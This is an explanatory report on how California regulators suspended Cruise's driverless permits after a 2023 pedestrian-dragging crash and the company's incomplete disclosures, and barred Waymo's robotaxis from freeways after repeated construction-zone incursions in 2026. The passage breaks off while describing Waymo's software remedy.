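# What robotaxi permit suspensions teach about withdrawing autonomous systems after incidents

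## What is a robotaxi permit, and who can take it away?

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026, the DMV barred the driverless cars of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, from the state's freeways after several of them had driven into construction zones. It let the rest of Waymo's service continue.

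A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with no human driver in the car. In California, a car may drive itself on a public road only under the DMV's rules, which the agency last revised in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers public use. A robotaxi permit is the permission a company gets under these rules. The company needs it for every driverless trip, so the DMV can respond to a dangerous incident by withdrawing some or all of the permission. Most AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or other software, need no permit, so an agency usually has nothing similar to suspend when an agent does harm.

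### How a company runs a fleet, and how it stops one

A robotaxi's automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake, watch the road and decide how to respond to what is on it. A company normally runs the same software in all its cars of one type, so when one car causes a crash, the state has to worry that the others may have the same fault. It doesn't have this worry when it suspends a human taxi driver's licence after a crash. Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, and the June recall, to which KQED's *Hazard to Public Safety* (2026) links, covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis, far more than had driven into the zones.

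Companies send software fixes to their cars over the air, without calling them into a workshop, so a faulty update can reach the fleet as fast as a good one. If a new version turns out worse, the company can do a rollback, which means returning a deployed system to an earlier version or a narrower set of permissions. For a robotaxi, that could mean restoring last month's software, or keeping this month's but barring the car from freeways.

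The California DMV distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes a robotaxi in real time, from a remote assistant, who does not drive. The assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, can set it a new goal, and can tell it to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop. Assistants must also be able to immobilise the car. Both roles depend on a two-way communication link, and the company must continuously monitor the car and the link whenever nobody is in the driver's seat.

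With these links a company can stop its whole fleet from a control centre. The current rules depend on that ability, because a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency official tells it to clear the area. In 2023 Cruise learned of the DMV's decision at 10:30 in the morning and said it would stop all its driverless operations in San Francisco, KQED reported that week. The DMV cannot stop the cars itself, so it orders the company to stop them. It also depends on the company for much of what it knows, because the company watches its cars all day and the DMV mostly sees reports. This gap between what a company and its regulator know about the company's system is the information asymmetry.

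### The three permit stages

*California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the 2026 rules by the law firm Sidley, describes three ascending steps.

1. **Testing with a safety driver.** A trained person sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over at once. The company must cover at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode before it can apply for the next permit.
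2. **Driverless testing.** The seat may now be empty. The company must cover another 50,000 miles, and it must keep its permit for testing with a driver valid, or it loses the basis for this one.
3. **Deployment.** The company may put the cars into public use, outside any testing programme.

Those distances apply to ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, and low-speed vehicles need 10,000. Members of the public may ride in test cars only if the company takes no money for the ride.

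Besides meeting the mileage requirement, a company applying for deployment submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case and must be satisfied on that point before it issues the permit, but it cannot be very sure. Sidley quotes a summary of statistical research according to which driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. By comparison, 50,000 miles is only a screening test. Because California lets cars onto the road with a good deal still unknown about them, the power to remove them matters more than it would if the permit were proof of safety.

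Few companies get as far as a deployment permit. A 2026 paper from the California State Assembly lists 36 companies with a permit for testing with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that have received one for driverless testing. It lists Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, though another passage gives the current number as "one or two".

Each driverless permit also limits the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which a vehicle may drive itself. These limits are called the operational design domain, and they vary widely. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), its first driverless deployment permit for passenger service, issued to Cruise in 2022, allowed 30 cars on select San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain or fog. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit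 Holders* (2025) lists Waymo's deployment permit as covering many cities and counties, at all hours, in all weather and at all speeds.

A company that wants to widen its domain must send the California DMV an amended application. It needs one for a new type of road, a new area, different hours, another vehicle model, or a top speed more than 15 miles an hour above the approved one. For most companies that means another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Because the permit specifies all these things separately, the DMV can also remove them separately, for example by withdrawing permission for freeways but not for city streets. A deployment permit has no expiry date, so the DMV cannot end it by refusing a renewal, and it lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV acts.

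### Who holds which power

California splits control over robotaxis between two agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the CPUC, which also licenses limousines and other hired cars, decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. According to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which was proposed in September of that year, the state legislature gave the DMV the job of regulating autonomous vehicles, while the CPUC's authority over passenger carriers comes from the state constitution and the Public Utilities Code.

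The CPUC runs pilot and deployment programmes, each with one version for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without. Companies may charge fares only in the deployment programmes, which first require a deployment permit from the DMV, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. For driverless service, a company must also submit a passenger safety plan that covers matters such as how riders identify the right car, how they reach a person during the trip, and what the company does about hostile people inside or outside the vehicle.

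Waymo's recent expansion shows how the two approvals fit together. The DMV approved new areas of Northern and Southern California for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo sent the CPUC its revised safety plan in January 2026, and the CPUC approved it on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the letter that records the approval, leaves it to the DMV to decide whether the cars can drive safely. A company needs the DMV's permit to meet the CPUC's conditions, but it may still drive its cars empty if it loses only its CPUC permit.

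The federal government issues no operating permits. Under federal law, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards or obtain an exemption, according to an earlier version of the state rules in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopts those standards, requires companies to report crashes, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. A company that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the California DMV a copy the same day, and a company applying for a deployment permit must give the DMV the past year's crash reports. NHTSA had already opened an investigation into Cruise when the DMV suspended the company's permits in October 2023, but an investigation alone does not take cars off the road.

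A bill pending in Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems into interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley. It is uncertain how much of their power to withdraw permits states would keep under such a law.

Cities have little formal power. A company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of its service, but it does not need their consent. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion, partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, and argued that cities and counties should have a say. CPUC staff replied that local control was a broader policy matter, which the commission handles through rulemaking rather than approvals for single companies. In 2023, San Francisco's city attorney asked the CPUC to revisit its decision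 to let Cruise and Waymo expand, but had received no answer by the time the DMV acted.

The 2026 rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), give local officials two narrower tools. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident. Police can write a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must tell the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. The officer cannot act on the permit, but the notice brings the violation to the DMV's attention, and the DMV can.

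### From a voluntary pause to revocation

A trigger is the fact or finding that allows or obliges someone to withdraw a system. Withdrawal can range from a company choosing to take some of its cars off the road temporarily to the company losing its permit. The table lists the forms of withdrawal from mildest to most severe.

| Form of withdrawal | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The company | Whatever service the company chooses, for as long as it chooses |
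| Recall with a software update | Usually the company, which reports a safety defect to NHTSA | Often nothing: the cars receive new software and may keep driving |
| Operational restriction | The DMV | Part of the service, such as freeway trips; the permit stays valid for the rest |
| Suspension | The DMV or the CPUC, each for its own permit | Everything the permit allows, until the agency lifts the order |
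| Revocation | The DMV or the CPUC, each for its own permit | Everything the permit allows; the agency cancels the permit |

The ranking is by legal force, and an action that ranks lower can stop more cars. After the DMV's freeway order, Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order covers only California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California DMV has no authority in the last three, so Waymo chose to take its cars off the freeways there and can send them back without asking the DMV.

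In a robotaxi recall, the company reports a defect, writes new software and sends it to the cars, which seldom have to be brought in. In California, the DMV may also immediately suspend deployment of any cars under an open recall that concerns the automated driving system.

The DMV's operational restrictions can cut the number of cars, shrink the area, exclude a type of road or certain weather, shorten the hours, or require a person in the vehicle. The Waymo order excluded freeways from both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If the order had covered only the deployment permit, Waymo might have kept testing empty cars on the same freeways.

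The DMV must give 30 days' written notice for most withdrawals, but it can act at once on certain grounds, including a finding of "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV gave this reason for its freeway order. An imminent hazard is an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The DMV can therefore stop the cars before it knows why they failed.

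A regulator can suspend one permit and leave others in force. In 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits but not its permit for testing with a safety driver, which in effect sent the company back to the first stage. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's authority to carry members of the public, paying or not. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists even Cruise's permit for passenger service with a safety driver as suspended, so the CPUC's order went further than the DMV's in that respect.

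A revocation formally cancels the permit, but under the DMV's current deployment rules a company can have it lifted the same way as a suspension or a restriction. Once the company has satisfied the DMV that it has dealt with the deficiencies, the DMV must lift the order.

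## Why did California suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023?

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian on 2 October and then dragged her, and because Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging. The car had stopped with the woman underneath it before driving on. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, but Cruise did not mention it when it briefed the DMV at 11:30.

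### The summer of 2023

Until August 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night. At other hours it had to use a safety driver or give the ride for free, according to a CPUC resolution on Cruise's request to expand. San Francisco officials opposed the expansion and complained that driverless cars had blocked fire engines and other emergency vehicles. The city asked the CPUC to make Cruise and Waymo meet safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August the CPUC nevertheless let both companies run robotaxis in the city at all hours.

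About a week later, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, as McCarthy (2023) reported in *Boost in Crashes Involving Driverless Cabs Has CA Officials Applying Brakes*. A Cruise car had collided with a fire truck late on 17 August, injuring the car's passenger, and the DMV was already looking into another recent crash. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the DMV finished its investigation.

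Hull (2023) described the fleet cut as an order, but the DMV said it had "requested" the cut, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise's permits did not change, so the cut was closer to a voluntary pause of half the fleet than to an operational restriction. Cruise did not expect the limit to last. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, had arranged to visit the company's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet.

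### The crash of 2 October

After the crash, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to look for the technical cause. Cruise filed both reports with the CPUC in January 2024, after removing passages from Exponent's report that it considered confidential (Cruise, 2024). Both firms relied largely on Cruise's data, documents and employees.

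At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. On the far side a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

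The Cruise car's automated driving system had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not plan for a collision in the next lane throwing her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed in front of the car 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking the moment she landed. It started braking about half a second later and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her.

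A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Braking slightly earlier might have reduced the force of the impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

The car's next action is much harder to excuse. Just before the impact, its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classed the impact as a side collision. If it had classed the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to this kind of side collision by pulling over into the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

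The car stopped less than two seconds after hitting her, paused for under a tenth of a second, and moved off again. It was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so it kept looking for a place to stop. It reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as a person's or track them.

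The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The system treated this as a fault in the car, which triggered an immediate stop 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Otherwise, the car could have kept searching for a stopping place for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car followed its programming, using a wrong estimate of where the woman was. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. Cruise was right to say that the Nissan's driver had caused the collision, but that does not explain why its own car then dragged the woman 20 feet.

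### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At first most people at Cruise did not know about the dragging. Within minutes the car had sent a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting the woman and the woman falling in front of the Cruise car, but the video ended before the car started moving again. Early news reports blamed Cruise alone, and the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's emergency meetings that night focused almost entirely on correcting this account. Shortly before one in the morning, Cruise published a statement about the Nissan. Its press officers also prepared to tell reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, not yet knowing this was false.

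Some people working for Cruise had seen signs of the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos and noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest. Two remote assistants in Arizona had been connected to the car. According to notes a Cruise employee took more than a week later, one recalled seeing and hearing bumps, and the other had seen the car pulling over. Nobody at Cruise seems to have asked them about it before then, and Quinn Emanuel never managed to interview either.

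The best evidence was a 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the whole sequence. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data.

At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on another one or two car lengths, which he had worked out from data. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood believed so. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the car's movement was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

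The senior leaders considered correcting the press statement but decided against it. One person told Quinn Emanuel that they feared the company would lose credibility if it edited a published statement. Press officers kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. *Forbes* broke the story of the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician. Cruise dropped the line only on 13 October, after a lawyer objected.

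Around midday on 3 October, engineers showed Cruise's leaders a chart of the car's movements. Safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

### What Cruise told each agency

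Cruise began contacting its regulators about three hours after the crash and met most of them the next day. It usually played a video at such meetings and answered questions, assuming the video needed no explanation. Wood was to play the video at every meeting, from a home computer with a poor connection.

| Time on 3 October | Who Cruise briefed | The video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | San Francisco mayor's office | Played twice, with connection problems | Nobody discussed it |
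| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Froze or went blank; Wood also paused it at the impact and did not restart it | Nobody discussed it |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | Nobody discussed it |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | None | The Cruise employee did not mention it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Played in full several times | Officials noticed it, asked, and got an answer |

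Cruise's staff knew before the NHTSA meeting that the dragging mattered. According to notes from their preparation, a senior lawyer called it the "biggest issue candidly", and they drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved. NHTSA did not ask that in the meeting, but it had emailed that morning to request an account of how the car behaved before and "following impact", so Cruise had no good reason to wait for the question.

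Wood also agreed with an NHTSA official, or perhaps told the official (recollections differ), that the last thing to do was move a car with a pedestrian underneath. Wood probably meant that the car had to stay put while rescuers freed the woman. Weeks later, colleagues worried that the remark could have led NHTSA to conclude that the car had never moved. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon, using an upload link the agency had provided.

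Cruise's employee and the CPUC analyst agree that the employee did not show the video at the CPUC briefing, but they disagree about whether the employee offered to. The employee recalled offering and getting a refusal. The analyst declared under oath that the employee made no such offer. Messages between Cruise employees, written before the CPUC made any complaint, support the employee's account.

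Cruise's early written reports also left out the dragging. At 8:28 that morning, its head of government affairs had emailed Gordon a summary of the crash that didn't mention it. NHTSA requires companies to file a report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days, with details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. A lawyer who had discussed the dragging that morning was among those who had to approve the report, but nobody asked whether to include it. In the 10-day report, the same paralegal wrote that there were "no updates", and no lawyer checked it. The 30-day report, filed in early November, included the dragging only because General Motors and Cruise's chief legal officer insisted.

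The CPUC asked for information on 5 October and gave Cruise two weeks to respond. On 19 October, the deadline, Cruise replied that the car had pulled out of its lane before its final stop. Cruise attached the full video but did not mention in its written answers that the car had dragged someone.

### What did the DMV see on 3 October?

The California DMV says Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit, the agency wrote that it learned of the car's later movement only from another, unnamed government agency, and that it received the missing footage from Cruise on 13 October.

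Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, though with interruptions. One disagreed and supported the DMV's account. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, not the full video. A check of Wood's computer confirmed that Wood had the full video and had shared the screen for over 20 minutes, but could not establish which file the officials saw.

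On 13 October, when Cruise showed the DMV a different, nine-minute recording, a DMV official reportedly objected that this was not what they had seen before and asked for "the 9 camera view". The remark fits either side's account of whether the DMV had already seen the full video, because the 14-second and 12-second clips also had nine camera views, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

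The meeting with city officials counts somewhat against Cruise. The full video played properly there, and the officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. Two Cruise employees who had never seen the video also noticed it immediately. If the DMV and Highway Patrol officials had seen the same footage clearly, at least one of them would probably have noticed too. Some Cruise employees suggested that those officials had looked away in shock. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the officials quite possibly could not see the dragging, which would reconcile most of the testimony.

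Quinn Emanuel also considered the argument about the video irrelevant, which seems right because everyone agrees that no Cruise employee told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman. At most, Wood mentioned that the car had entered a minimal risk condition, and nobody could have inferred the dragging from that.

By 10 October the DMV was asking for footage that continued until police told Cruise's remote assistant to disable the system. Cruise delayed for three days while its staff debated what to hand over. It then showed a nine-minute recording without the lower front camera views, which showed the impact and the movement most clearly. Cruise uploaded the full video later that day. At a meeting on 16 October, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused the company of misleading them, and one argued that Cruise had a duty to disclose such things without being asked.

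### Did Cruise mean to hide it?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It argued mainly that concealment would have made little sense because Cruise could hardly expect the DMV not to find out. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the day of the DMV meeting and played it to three city agencies that afternoon.

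The argument is good evidence against an organised plan but weaker evidence about individuals' intentions. Employees reported hearing that colleagues were relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled a remark that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel replied that this relief does not prove earlier intent. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and its clients were the companies under investigation.

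The firm nonetheless harshly criticized Cruise's conduct, blaming poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No single person was in charge of telling the agencies what had happened. The chief legal officer said they went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The crisis team disbanded less than a day after the crash. In a blog post, Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and promised to act on all its recommendations.

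### The four legal grounds

The DMV issued two orders on 24 October, one for each driverless permit, and gave two grounds in each. The second order, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), covers the driverless testing permit.

| Permit | Rule at the time | Ground | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 228.20(b)(6) | The vehicles' performance shows that they are not safe for public operation | The driving |
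| Deployment | 228.20(b)(3) | The company misrepresented safety information | The silence on 3 October |
| Driverless testing | 227.42(c) | Public safety requires immediate suspension | The driving |
| Driverless testing | 227.42(b)(5) | An act or omission by the company makes its testing an unreasonable risk | The silence on 3 October |

The car's driving alone would probably have been enough to justify the suspension legally. The rules list the grounds separately, and under 227.42(c) the DMV must suspend a testing permit immediately when safety requires it. The DMV claimed only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian, and it did not have to prove that the whole fleet was dangerous. The car in the crash had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that cars under the testing permit might share the problem. Cruise's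 own staff had asked about grounding the fleet the day after the crash, and the company's recall in November confirmed that the fault affected more than one car.

Cruise's omission is a less certain basis for suspension, at least for the deployment permit, because misrepresentation usually means making a false statement. Cruise could also have disputed what it had shown the DMV. The testing rule fits better because it explicitly covers omissions. The DMV argued that the omission kept it from judging the cars' safety in time, which is plausible, since it cannot restrict cars for a fault it does not know about. But of the four grounds, only 227.42(c) mentions immediate suspension. If the omission had been the only problem, the DMV might have had to give notice first.

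Cruise's silence seems to have mattered a great deal in the suspension, which Quinn Emanuel called a "self-inflicted wound". The DMV had the full video from 13 October and left the permits in place for another 11 days. On 23 October a political consultant, citing an official in the governor's office, told Cruise that the DMV was considering revocation and was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video. In August, after crashes that led to no dispute about disclosure, the DMV had asked Cruise only to reduce its fleet.

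Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been open about the crash. Quinn Emanuel did not ask the DMV for its reasons, and 11 days is not long for an agency to study a crash and prepare two orders. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended the permits sooner because of the driving alone.

Vogt phoned Gordon on the morning of the suspension and asked whether the DMV really wanted to act over an accident that a human driver had started. The DMV issued the orders anyway. Cruise had five days to request a hearing about the deployment permit and 60 for the testing permit, but a request would not have delayed either suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives no end date. To get the permits back, Cruise had to supply an analysis of the cause, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared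 complete data at the start.

### Recall, departures and fines

Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas. *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported the halt on 27 October. Cruise told NHTSA that no new incident had prompted the halt and that it would continue drives with people at the wheel. It later paused those drives too.

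On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 automated driving systems. It said the cars could pull over after some collisions when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise had written a software update that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October, and it promised to install the update before any driverless car returned to service.

Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings. Cruise said that nine left in December, and that its chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications had also left since the crash. On 14 December, Cruise announced that it was cutting 24% of its workforce.

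The CPUC opened its own case on 1 December, ordering Cruise to show why it should not face a penalty for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. The comments were in a 24 October blog post, in which Cruise wrote that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) put the possible fine at around $1.5 million.

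Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay more, for instance $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days before the CPUC got the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission accepted the settlement on 20 June 2024, according to the CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024).

Claims Journal (2024) reported the $112,500 fine as the maximum penalty the CPUC could impose. It was the maximum at $7,500 a day, but the judge had also mentioned other sections of the law under which the CPUC could have set a different amount. The commission turned down calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). It also kept Cruise's passenger permit suspended and gave no date for its return, according to NBC Bay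 Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*, although some coverage suggested that the settlement might put the company's driverless taxis back on the road.

The federal penalties came later and were larger. On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order, a binding settlement, over Cruise's incomplete crash reports. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million, report regularly on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

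In November Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over what its managers had left out when they briefed NHTSA (Lee, 2024, *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident*). In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission makes it hard to read Quinn Emanuel's report as fully clearing Cruise, although the firm's defence of the company rested mostly on the meetings and videos of 3 October, not on the written reports.

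The three fines total just over $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told or failed to tell the authorities. No agency fined it for dragging the woman. According to SFist, Cruise paid her $8 million in a private settlement, almost four times the total of the fines.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise could still test with a safety driver in California, but it began its return elsewhere. In spring 2024 it put cars with people at the wheel on the road in Phoenix, and it later added Dallas and Houston. In September it announced a small return to the San Francisco Bay Area. Human drivers would first map the streets, and Cruise then planned to test up to five self-driving cars with safety drivers.

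On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business, and it moved the technical work to driver assistance for private cars. By then, Cruise had not carried a passenger in a driverless car for more than 13 months, and its driverless permits in California were still suspended.

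## Why did California bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in 2026?

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones after Waymo tried to fix the problem. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 automated driving systems in June. It updated the software in all of them and resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed work zone south of San Francisco. There are no reports of injuries from any of these incidents.

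### Freeway rides for passengers

The CPUC gave Waymo permission to charge for freeway trips around the beginning of March 2024, long before the company offered any. The permission covered freeways in San Francisco, down the Peninsula as far as Sunnyvale, and in parts of Los Angeles County. Until then, Waymo had tested its cars on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, and it had no date for offering freeway rides to the public, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024).

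The rides began about 20 months later, on 12 November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A select group of riders got access first, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Waymo said it would offer a freeway route when it was "meaningfully faster", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Riders could now travel between San Francisco and San José, including its airport. Waymo also offered freeway trips in Miami by May 2026 and in Austin by November 2026.

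Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts now wonder why freeways, once considered the easiest roads for self-driving cars, seem to be the hardest. Roadworks may be part of the answer. A fully open freeway normally has no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, but in a work zone, cones override the painted lanes, people stand on the road, and the layout can change from one night to the next. At freeway speed, a car also has less time to identify what is ahead, and a mistake does more damage.

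### Thirteen incursions in the spring

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. On 19 April this happened five more times. Waymo gave these dates in the defect report it later filed with the federal regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). All six incidents involved closures that road authorities had planned, so in principle Waymo could have routed its cars around them.

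Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made "operational mitigations", including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. Waymo did not say in the report how long the restrictions lasted or which freeways they covered. The restrictions did not keep its cars off the Bay Area's freeways on 18 May.

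That day, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction. They were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. If the company's first measures mainly addressed planned closures and ramps, they would have done little to stop a car from crossing a row of cones.

"The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," said Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the seven cars (The Washington Times, 2026). In a post the next day, reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), Slade wrote that the car had gone through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo did not mention a police pursuit in its report. But the software update that followed also improved how cars that may be in a work zone respond to emergency vehicles,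 so Waymo seems to have found a problem with that response.

### What was wrong with the software

Waymo described the defect as a car entering a freeway construction zone and driving through it at speed because the system failed to recognise the zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

These faults need different repairs. A car that fails to recognise a work zone may treat the closed lane as an ordinary empty one. Better recognition would not help a car with the wrong priorities, which may detect the cones and cross them anyway because it gives more weight to something else, such as a truck moving into its lane. Slade's account of lanes merging around the car fits a problem with priorities, though one passenger's impression is not enough to confirm it. Waymo did not report how many of the 13 incursions each fault caused.

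In either case, the car also failed to slow down once it was inside. That may be the most dangerous failure, because workers have time to get out of the way of a car that has entered by mistake but is moving slowly.

### The pause and the recall

Waymo's committee met again on 19 May and restricted freeway driving until the company found and addressed the root causes. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all four areas where it offered them. Its Safety Board considered the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA on 12 June, according to the agency's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

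The recall covered 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving systems, every one that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, although it listed only 13 incursions and referred to unspecified "other events". A car that had never entered a work zone might never have encountered a layout that triggered the defect. Waymo's new Ojai vans use a sixth-generation system and should not be affected, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The recall was Waymo's second in just over a month, after one for cars that could drive onto flooded roads.

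Waymo's remedy included new software that was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones beforehand and to give a car more help from remote assistants if it entered one anyway.

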